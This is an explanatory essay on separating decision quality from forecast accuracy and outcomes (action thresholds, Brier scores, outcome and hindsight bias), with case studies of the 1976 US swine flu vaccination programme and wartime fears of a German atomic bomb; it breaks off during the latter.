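# When wrong forecasts lead to right decisions, and what that means for judging AI risk decisions

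## Judging a decision apart from its result

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain, distinguishes the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. A surgeon can choose well and still lose the patient, and driving drunk is a bad decision even if the driver gets home unhurt. Most important decisions also rest on a forecast, which can prove true or false regardless of how things turn out for the people who acted on it.

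Arguments about artificial intelligence often judge a decision by whether the forecast behind it came true. AI companies, charitable funders and governments have made expensive choices based on forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do and how much harm they might cause. Critics tend to blame everyone who prepared when a predicted date passes without the expected event. When a prediction comes true, its author gets credit for judgement as well as foresight. Neither inference is safe, for reasons found in statistics and psychology that long predate the present AI industry.

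### Forecasts, decisions and results

A forecast is accurate to the extent that it matches what happened. A definite prediction, such as rain on Saturday, is easy to check. A probability is harder to check, because an 8% chance of a flood is consistent with both a flood and a dry night. Statisticians therefore score forecasters over many events. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not.

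Decision quality is how good a choice was given the options, information and values the decision-maker had at the time. The forecast is part of that information but rarely all of it. Outcome quality is how good the result was, regardless of the reasoning behind the choice.

Crossing forecasts with results gives four combinations, all of them common in ordinary life.

| | Good result | Bad result |
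|---|---|---|
| **Right forecast** | A couple expects rain and moves the wedding lunch indoors. It pours, and the guests stay dry. | A homeowner expects a hard frost but never gets round to insulating the pipes. The frost comes and a pipe bursts. |
| **Wrong forecast** | A traveller leaves two hours early to beat a traffic jam. The roads are empty, but the security queue is so long that she would have missed her flight had she left at her usual time. | A gardener expects a mild night and leaves the seedlings outside. Frost kills them. |

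The traveller was wrong about the roads, but the spare time she had allowed covered a delay she had not thought of. The homeowner had an excellent forecast and did not act on it. The table does not show decision quality, which can vary within every cell. For example, leaving the seedlings out was sensible but unlucky if the gardener had checked three weather services and all of them forecast a mild night, but careless if the gardener had not checked at all.

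The statistician Mark Otto draws a related grid in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), crossing good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes. A good decision that ends badly is what poker players call a bad beat, and a bad decision that ends well is dumb luck. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices their poor reasoning, and they then repeat it. Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting".

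### The action threshold

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on what someone means to do with it. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C, whether or not the danger was real. Anyone who goes without pays L if the danger comes and nothing if it stays away, which at probability p averages out at p × L. Taking the precaution is the cheaper course when

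p × L > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) recommend this rule to people who use weather forecasts. If protection costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, they recommend protecting whenever the chance of damage is above 10%. People also set such thresholds informally. One everyday example in Rodwell (2020) is someone who takes the train to work instead of cycling once the chance of bad weather passes 30%. Under either rule, a person can be right to prepare for an event they think is quite unlikely, even if it doesn't happen.

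By the same arithmetic, a bad forecast can lead to a better choice than a good one. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 200, so it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 5%. The true probability is 8%. Ana forecasts 40%, so she takes the precaution and pays 10. Ben's forecast of 4% is much closer to the truth, but it falls below the threshold, so he skips the precaution and has an expected loss of 16 (8% of 200).

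| | Stated probability | Takes the precaution | Expected cost | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | yes | 10 | 0.176 |
| Ben | 4% | no | 16 | 0.075 |
| Someone who knows the true odds | 8% | yes | 10 | 0.074 |

For a stated probability f and a true probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term, here 0.0736, comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and even a forecaster who knew p could not get a lower expected score. Ben's error of 4 percentage points adds only 0.0016, while Ana's error of 32 points adds 0.1024. Ben is much the better forecaster by this measure, but he makes the more expensive choice.

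Ben's mistake is small but crosses the threshold, while Ana's is large but stays on the correct side. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), which audits the decisions of AI models, states the general point that an error that crosses the threshold changes what the model does, while a larger error on the same side may change nothing. A more accurate model can therefore produce worse decisions, as tests in fisheries and weather forecasting have found. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, give an example with a commercial AI service that reports probabilities. They fixed the facts so that the correct probability was exactly 69.4%. The penalty was 1 for a wrong reply and 0.10 for declining to reply, so the service should have replied only if it was at least 90% sure. Asked in one format, it reported 84%, which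 was too high but still led to the right decision under the rule, to decline. Asked in another, it reported 97%, which led to the decision to reply, with an expected penalty of about 0.31.

The Brier score is still a useful measure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain that it amounts to an average, over every possible ratio of cost to loss, of what a person would lose by acting on the forecasts. Ben chooses wrongly only when the ratio is between 4% and 8%, while Ana chooses wrongly across the much wider band from 8% to 40%, where her mistakes lose more. Ben is therefore the better choice to advise a crowd of strangers with unknown costs, though someone with a single decision to make at a threshold of 5% would have done better with Ana. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the score that averages only over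 the ratios a decision-maker could plausibly face, which seems the right fix when the stakes are at least roughly known.

That does not make Ana's choice a good decision. If the evidence she had pointed to 8%, she reasoned poorly and was lucky in where the threshold lay. If the precaution cost 60 instead, the threshold would be 30%, and Ana, still saying 40%, would pay 60 to avoid an expected loss of 16. An exaggerated fear does little harm only while precautions are cheap.

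The rule assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 10%. The true probability of 8% is then too low to justify acting, and Ben's inaction becomes the better choice. So people who agree on the probability can still disagree about whether to act, because they disagree about how well the precaution would work.

It also assumes that people should minimize average cost, which is doubtful when a single loss would be ruinous. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The warning system with the lowest average loss gave false alarms on 8% of harmless days, while the best system for limiting losses in the worst months gave them on 23%. The difference grows as the hazard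 becomes rarer. People who cannot afford the loss have reason to act when its probability is below C/L, although they will be wrong more often when they do.

### Outcome bias

Ben's choice is worse, but an observer who judges by results will nearly always prefer it. In 92 cases out of 100, nothing happens, and Ana has spent 10 while Ben has spent nothing.

Psychologists have found that people judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. The standard demonstration is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), which defines outcome bias as rating a decision higher or lower because of its result when the judge already knows everything the decider knew. In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve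 the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician goes ahead. Each student read this case twice, well apart in the questionnaire, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. The instructions asked students to rate the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

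The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Yet the physician knew the same things in both versions. The operation was also a good bet in both if we count only expected years of life, since a 92% chance of 15 more years comes to 13.8 years, compared with 10 without surgery.

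The students may have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out, in which case a death would be a reasonable ground for doubting the decision. The bias was smaller when the patient made the decision himself, 0.48 on average, which slightly supports this explanation. But hidden knowledge could not explain the results of a later experiment in the same paper. Forty people judged a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated him 7.5 for choosing the gamble when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated him lower for taking the $200 if they learned that the gamble would have won.

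Twenty students is a small sample, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the gap was 0.77. The original gaps were smaller, at 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the figures closely because every student in 1988 saw both endings.

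Their replication also differs from the original on whether people think outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey had asked eight of their students this question. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, which suggested that it was a lapse people would disown if someone pointed it out. In the larger study, only 44 people said that outcomes should not count. They too rated the decision higher after a success, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others thought that the result *should* count, and rated its importance above 4 on a five-point scale. Many people therefore seem to judge by results as a rule they would defend, and warning them about bias may not change their minds.

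*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, includes a starker version. The operation that ended in death carried a 2% risk of dying and the one that succeeded carried 8%, so the physician whose patient died had made the better decision given the odds. Respondents still rated that physician lower, at 0.88 against 1.66.

Professional training does not remove the effect. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands to mark the reasoning in six written cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered and others that there had been a clot. On average, supervisors gave the same reasoning 6.26 out of 10 when the outcome was good and 5.25,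 below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when it was bad. About 97% of their written comments dealt with the trainee's reasoning and hardly any with the patient's outcome, even though the reasoning was identical and could not explain the difference in marks.

In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency, though weaker, among 212 people judging hospital accidents. They rated staff responsibility at 2.99 out of 5 when the patient came to little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died, and recommendations to punish someone rose from 42 to 67. Experts in patient safety showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Otto describes a cruder protection that some poker professionals use. When they review a difficult hand together, the player describes the situation without revealing what he or she did or how the hand ended.

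### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It distorts people's estimates of the odds, whereas outcome bias can operate even when everyone agrees on them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began research on hindsight bias in the 1970s. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes an early study in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were, and later asked them to recall their answers. People who had thought a meeting with Chairman Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely.

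*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more recent experiment in which people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% with hindsight instructions and 50% with foresight instructions. Participants who had first answered in hindsight and were then told to answer as if they did not know the outcome lowered their estimates from 59% to 49%. They could largely undo the effect when asked, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who has to judge old decisions.

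The evidence for hindsight bias is less solid than for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, while the other two failed. The failures may have more to do with Fischhoff's materials, which were accounts of obscure historical events, than with the bias in general, but they are a reason not to rely on any single estimate of its size.

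Both biases make people judge a decision more harshly after a disaster. Hindsight bias makes the danger look as if it had been obvious, and outcome bias makes the decision look worse at any given level of danger. A written record of the probability, the reasons for it and the alternatives, made at the time of the decision, protects against hindsight bias because nobody has to reconstruct them from memory. It does much less against outcome bias, since the people in the surgery experiments had the 8% in front of them and still showed the bias.

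### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey point out that results are still useful when a judge does not know what the decider knew, because the outcome is a clue to it. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect before any inquiry that somebody made a bad decision, because people inside the programme may have had warnings that outsiders did not. Once an inquiry has established what those people knew, its findings should replace the suspicion.

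Results can also reveal the odds when they aren't already known. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns about the proportion of red cards, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck, putting the card back each time, learns nothing about it because the proportion was already known. What people learn from the draws can improve their next bet, but it can't change how wise an earlier bet was.

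A single result usually teaches very little. Suppose that good decisions of some kind succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, and that a judge who cannot inspect the reasoning starts out thinking a decision equally likely to be good or poor. After one success, the probability that it was good is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 58%.

After one failure, the probability that the decider is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. To be 95% sure, the judge needs odds of 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Starting from even odds, nine straight successes would be enough, but even a good decider fails three times in ten, and the failures undo much of the progress. For a good decider, the log of the odds rises by an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.082, per case. It has to rise by ln 19, or about 2.94, which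 takes about 36 cases on average.

All 36 have to be independent and similar. A surgeon or a poker player can build up such a record, but a government deciding whether to vaccinate a whole country, or a company deciding whether to release a new kind of AI model, cannot. A result is stronger evidence of a decision's quality when good and poor decisions have very different success rates. If good decisions succeeded 90% of the time and poor ones 10%, a single success would raise the judge's probability that the decision was good from 50% to 90%.

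When a danger is rare, it takes longer to tell from results which policy is better. If Ana and Ben face their choice ten times, there is still a 43% chance that the loss never happens. Ana would then have spent 100 on precautions and Ben nothing, so Ben would have the better results despite following the worse policy.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) argues that outcomes can serve as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decider had proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Helzner instead checks whether choices respond to probabilities and stakes as a stated standard of rationality requires, and tries this on two AI models sorting insurance claims, a task with no answer key. But someone can act with perfect consistency on absurd beliefs, so judging a decision also requires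 asking whether its forecast was reasonable given the evidence at the time. People can dispute that long after the result is known.

### Self-defeating forecasts

Some forecasts change the event they are about. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a self-defeating prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be incorrect. For example, a warning of rising Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In their simplified version, officials act whenever the stated chance of an outbreak is above one half, and their action always works, so no probability the forecaster could announce would turn out correct. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by estimating cases separately with and without distancing.

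However, only one of those two figures can be checked against what happened. Judging the warning requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if officials had chosen differently. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same problem in elections. If a betting market gives one side an 85% chance and that side loses, the market may have been wrong, or the high odds may have made supporters complacent, and no one can tell which from records of the event alone. Likewise, a quiet year after a warning is consistent with both a false alarm and a precaution that worked. Telling them apart requires a comparison, such as a similar place where people heard the warning and did nothing.

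## The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

In 1976 the United States government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came. Vaccination did not stop it, because the first injections came in October, eight months after the outbreak that had caused the alarm, and by then the virus had failed to spread anywhere, including in countries with no vaccination programme. The warning was therefore clearly a false alarm, whereas a quiet year after a warning usually leaves some doubt about whether the warning was wrong or the response worked.

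In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the decision from files and interviews with the people who made it. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, had asked them to draw lessons rather than assign blame.

### What officials knew in March

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey that had just filled with new recruits. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Many of the sick had A/Victoria, the influenza strain then in general circulation. But on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency in Atlanta, identified a swine influenza virus in samples from four men, including the one who had died. Further tests brought the known cases to thirteen. Antibodies in other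 recruits' blood suggested that many more had caught the virus without becoming seriously ill. The army estimated at the time that as many as 500 had been infected, while Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, put the number at more than 200. David Sencer was director of the CDC in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme under him.

People occasionally catch influenza from pigs, but these recruits had not been near any, so they must have caught it from one another. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the virus. Its surface proteins differed from those of circulating strains, and leading experts then believed that a pandemic always followed such a change. The virus also resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which caused an estimated 546,000 excess deaths in the United States (*Pandemic Influenza Planning,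 United States, 1978–2008*).

The discovery fit two theories about influenza pandemics, which Dowdle (2006) describes from his experience as the CDC's laboratory chief in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. According to one, pandemics came every ten or eleven years, so the next would arrive in the late 1970s. According to the other, old strains came back in sequence once enough people without immunity had been born, and the swine strain was next. Both theories rested on very few pandemics. Dowdle counts four from 1890 to 1968, separated by 28, 39 and 11 years, and sees no pattern.

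There was also evidence on the other side. By early March, health officials had searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and other countries and found no further person-to-person spread. Even at Fort Dix, A/Victoria had become the dominant strain. Most of the known swine flu cases had been mild.

### From private odds to a public certainty

The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist who had set out the eleven-year theory in the New York Times that February, thought a pandemic very likely. The advisers did not compare figures, because they considered them personal hunches rather than science. In an April and May survey that Dowdle describes, 15 scientists put the chance of further swine flu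 outbreaks at 10%, and expected any epidemic to resemble those of 1957 and 1968, which were far milder than 1918.

These odds disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. In a memorandum finished on 13 March, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that there "will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall" and that projections showed a million American deaths. Mathews had asked for the probability and been told it was "unknown". He took this to mean it was above zero, and thought even 2% or 5% would oblige the government to act, since no politician could defend having done nothing if the pandemic came.

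Mathews's forecast was simply wrong, but one quiet winter cannot show that the advisers' private odds were.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, heard no objections, and announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". One person at the meeting later regretted not telling him to delay injections until the threat was real.

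### Making the vaccine and giving it

Ford's announcement committed the government both to making the vaccine and to injecting it, although only manufacture was urgent. Influenza vaccine is made in fertilized hens' eggs. The manufacturers had just finished the next winter's supply and would normally have slaughtered the roosters. They could not then have resumed production for several months. Injections could not begin before the summer. But Sencer's memorandum presented a single "go or no go" choice, and none of its four options was to make the vaccine and store it.

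Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington and one of the CDC's advisers, was concerned that an injection can't be undone, whereas unused vaccine only costs money. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. At the March meeting he asked at what point, given the progress of the preparations and of the disease, they would stop preparing to immunize everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that he asked seriously and that nobody answered. Alexander was so mild-mannered that other members barely remembered him raising the subject.

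In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg generalise Alexander's question: what evidence, on which things, when and why, would make us change course, and to what? They would have preferred explicit probabilities, but they expected doctors to keep refusing to give them, so they offer this question as a substitute. An expert who will not say "10%" may still be willing to say that a southern hemisphere winter without swine flu would change the plan.

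Sencer had gone over his reasons for dismissing a stockpile with his staff the day before the meeting. An injection takes two weeks to protect anyone, but infection takes only a few days, and air travellers could meanwhile carry the virus across the country. CDC officials later argued that most immunization programmes would need two or three months, while a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. A colleague also warned Sencer that it would sound bad politically if people died and it came out that the government had made a vaccine and put it in the refrigerator.

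Whether Sencer or Alexander was right depends largely on how much protection the country would have lost by waiting. An example shows why. Its numbers are made up, except for the $100 million cost of manufacture, which comes from Sencer's memorandum.

Suppose a pandemic would do $10 billion of damage, counting deaths and illness. Making the vaccine would cost $100 million. Giving it to everyone would cost another $400 million, counting clinics, side effects, lost working time and the neglect of other health programmes. Vaccinating everyone in advance would prevent 60% of the damage. Stockpiling the vaccine and giving it only after a second outbreak would prevent 40%, because some people would be vaccinated too late. For simplicity, assume that a second outbreak happens only if a pandemic is coming.

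If the pandemic comes, stored vaccine prevents damage of 4,000 and costs 400 to inject, a net gain of 3,600. With p as the probability of a pandemic, making the vaccine in order to store it is worthwhile when

p × 3,600 > 100, or p > 2.8%.

Injecting everyone at once, instead of waiting, prevents a further 2,000 of damage if the pandemic comes and wastes 400 if it does not. It is worthwhile when

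p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 400, or p > 16.7%.

So manufacture and immediate injection have different action thresholds. The table gives the average total cost of each policy under the same made-up numbers.

| Chance of a pandemic | Do nothing | Make and store, inject after a second outbreak | Make and inject at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 228 | 580 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 740 | 900 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,380 | 1,300 |

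At 10%, the best policy is to make the vaccine and hold it, but injecting everyone at once still beats doing nothing, by 900 to 1,000. An official who had to choose between "go" and "no go" would be right to say "go", and would never learn that there was a better option. The advisers' private estimates ranged from 2% to 20%, from below the lower threshold to above the upper one. On these numbers, an adviser at 2% should have opposed even making the vaccine, while one at 20% should have wanted injections as soon as possible. They agreed only because they had not compared their estimates.

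Different assumptions favour Sencer. If the virus spread so fast that late injections prevented only 10% of the damage, then at a 10% chance of a pandemic the stockpile would cost 1,040 on average, which is worse than doing nothing, and immediate injection would be best at 900. So a good part of the dispute was about whether clinics could vaccinate people before the virus reached them. Neustadt and Fineberg found the CDC's staff study of this weak. Its writers assumed, for example, that emergency clinics would close one day a week, and did not consider training a reserve of vaccinators in advance. One state health commissioner, a sceptic, claimed afterwards that his state could have reached everyone it was ever going to reach in six weeks, but no pandemic tested this.

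### A summer without cases

The CDC hoped to begin injections in July. In June, field trials showed that a single dose of one type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or fevers, and a single dose of the other type did not immunize them. Sabin, who had stood beside Ford in March, now argued for keeping the vaccine and trained volunteers ready. Nobody had found swine flu, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was nearing its peak. Sencer opposed him, state officials said their plans had gone too far to change, and most of the advisers agreed with them.

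The insurance industry then refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine. By late July, about 100 million doses were sitting in bulk. This gave the country an accidental stockpile and a natural opportunity to reconsider. On 19 July, Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt by then that the odds were dropping every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg remark, an estimate of "unknown" cannot be lowered. In *Swine flu of 1976*, a 2009 interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Fineberg made the same complaint about "possible", which can describe a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

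A stated probability would have fallen. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a pandemic in March was 10%, and that a coming pandemic had a 70% chance of showing itself somewhere by September. If no cases appear, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 3.2%.

In the example above, that is still enough to justify having made the vaccine, but far too little to justify vaccinating everyone. But a summer without outbreaks did not rule out a pandemic. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 the first outbreak came in April and widespread outbreaks did not come until late summer.

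Congress ended the insurance dispute in August by making the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine. It acted after several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia died of an illness that for a few days looked as if it might be swine flu. The illness was Legionnaires' disease, which was unknown at the time.

Injections began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The CDC had set up an unusually thorough system for detecting side effects and soon received reports from several states. Vaccinated people appeared to have eleven times the usual risk of the syndrome. Their risk was still only about 1 in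 105,000, and their risk of dying from it 1 in 2 million, which would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. By then doctors had found only one new case of swine flu with no direct link to pigs, in Missouri.

### Which criticisms depend on the outcome

Four days after the suspension, the New York Times ran an article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco". Fineberg has since compared the problem to insuring a house. Someone who advises against insurance because the house will not burn down this year will nearly always be right about the fire, but the advice is still foolish when given.

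The complaint that the government wasted its money rests almost entirely on the outcome. Sencer and Millar weigh the programme's $137 million cost against the immense cost of a pandemic, and this is a good defence of making the vaccine. The damage from Guillain-Barré syndrome also looks so bad only because there was no influenza pandemic to compare it with. The 1957 pandemic, mild by the standards of 1918, killed more than 60,000 Americans. Fineberg, Sencer and Millar agree that in a pandemic the side effect would hardly have mattered.

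But Alexander's objection to injecting healthy people without a clear need does not depend on how many fell ill. He made it in March, before anyone knew about the side effect, and it would have been just as reasonable if the vaccine had proved harmless. Leaving the odds unstated, merging two decisions into one and not answering his question would also have been mistakes even if the pandemic had come.

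Some of the programme's failings would have looked much worse in a pandemic. The deadly wave of 1918 began in August, but the 1976 programme vaccinated nobody before October. Children are among the main spreaders of influenza, yet by November there was only enough suitable vaccine for about one child in twelve. Several scientists had asked in March for a trial of two doses in children, but the planners did not take up the idea. If the virus had returned on the 1918 timetable, investigators would probably have asked why the government was so slow.

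The CDC's loss of credibility is harder to classify. It happened because no pandemic came, but nearly all the advisers had thought that the more likely outcome. Neustadt and Fineberg therefore blame Sencer for concentrating on the worst case and giving little thought to how the agency would look if there were no pandemic.

*Reflections* makes its boldest claim when it says that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". It argues that making injections conditional on a second outbreak would have served the country well even if that outbreak had occurred. This is a judgement about the decision, meant to hold whatever happened, but it depends on the disputed question of speed. Sencer and Millar reply that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. This principle supports ordering the vaccine in March, but it is a weaker defence of the injections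 in October, when officials had seven more months of evidence and had hardly used it. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin immunization deserves "serious question and debate", and that a presidential launch made the programme harder to change or stop.

### The World Health Organization's choice to wait

On 7 and 8 April the World Health Organization (WHO) brought influenza experts from more than a dozen countries to Geneva. The first option in their recommendations was to make vaccine and store it in bulk while watching for further cases. This later looked far wiser than the American plan. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, argues that the experts had little choice. Britain's main manufacturer made about a million doses a year and could perhaps have reached three million. China could not make enough of the standard vaccine for its population. D. A. Henderson, who led the WHO's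 smallpox campaign and had met the European manufacturers, wrote to Neustadt in 1979 that the decision might look sound and rational but was "borne of necessity".

The experts also heard about a British experiment in which researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. One became moderately ill, two mildly ill and three showed no symptoms. The experiment gave little evidence that the virus was harmless, because it involved only six people and the researchers had grown the virus in eggs, which tends to weaken it.

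Dehner thinks that waiting would have failed if a pandemic had come. In 1957 and 1968 the epidemic peaked less than six months after the virus was discovered, and in 1976 the international surveillance network still had large gaps. A country that waited for more cases before starting production would have had no vaccine in time. But US manufacturers produced more than 156 million doses by mid-December. If the United States had stored this vaccine and waited to use it, it would have risked a delay of weeks or months in protecting people, rather than having no protection at all.

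The WHO's advice had a better justification than necessity. Dowdle, who helped to draft it, notes that by April about three months had passed with no sign of the virus spreading anywhere. That was a good reason to delay injections but not manufacture, although countries that had made no vaccine came through the winter as safely as those that had a stockpile.

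## The atomic bomb and the missile gap

In the 1940s and again in the late 1950s, many American scientists and officials wrongly believed that an enemy was ahead in building a decisive weapon. They were judging a rival government, which, unlike the virus in 1976, could hide its plans or bluff. Both times, the United States built the weapon itself and kept building after learning of the mistake.

### Why physicists feared a German bomb

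In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd had realized in 1933 that a reaction that released enough neutrons would multiply, and had kept the idea secret because of its military uses. By April 1939 a French team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to do this. That month German officials held a secret meeting on fission and began a secret project, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

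Szilárd and other refugees persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939). Its evidence about Germany was that the country had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. Einstein called a bomb "conceivable", though much less certain than a chain reaction, and did not predict that Germany would build one first. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep the government in touch with the physicists, look into a supply of uranium ore and help find money for university experiments.

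Even without spies, there were good reasons to worry about a German bomb. Werner Heisenberg and other German physicists were leaders in the field, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out in a few days how a bomb made of uranium-235, the rare fissile form of the metal, could explode. They had trained under many of the same teachers as the physicists still in Germany, so they had good reason to think Heisenberg could do the same. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee also reminded Americans in its report that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since 1940.

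### What Germany was doing

Germany never made the large effort that they feared. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army reviewed its uranium project in February 1942 and handed it back to a civilian research council. In June, Heisenberg and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but not in the time available. Many accounts date Germany's decision to this meeting, but *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* treats the meeting as confirming an earlier decision. Germany spent roughly 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war. The American Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, hundreds of times as much.

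Historians still dispute how hard the Germans tried to build a bomb. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Walker (1990) argues that the Germans had a real weapons programme and knew what they were doing. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) reply that nobody in Germany ever worked out the basic physics of a bomb, so there was no real weapons programme. But they think an all-out effort starting by mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs in 1944, though the odds were poor. The Allied physicists were therefore more wrong about what Germany would choose to do than about what it could conceivably have done.

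The Germans made the opposite mistake. According to Gottstein (2016), a former colleague who defends Heisenberg in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Heisenberg thought a bomb was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies as well as Germany's own. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded Heisenberg and other captured scientists as they heard about Hiroshima. In the transcript quoted in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Heisenberg suggests that some American dilettante has fooled the authorities with a device that does not work.

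### What the Allies knew, and when

Reassuring evidence reached Britain early. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme, as prominent physicists were still publishing on many subjects. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the previous six months of papers and found little to alarm them. That year the British intelligence officer R. V. Jones noticed that German journals had begun printing fission research done in 1940 and 1941 but submitted only in early 1942. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), Jones concluded that Germany had been pursuing a bomb early in the war. The release of the papers suggested that it no longer was.

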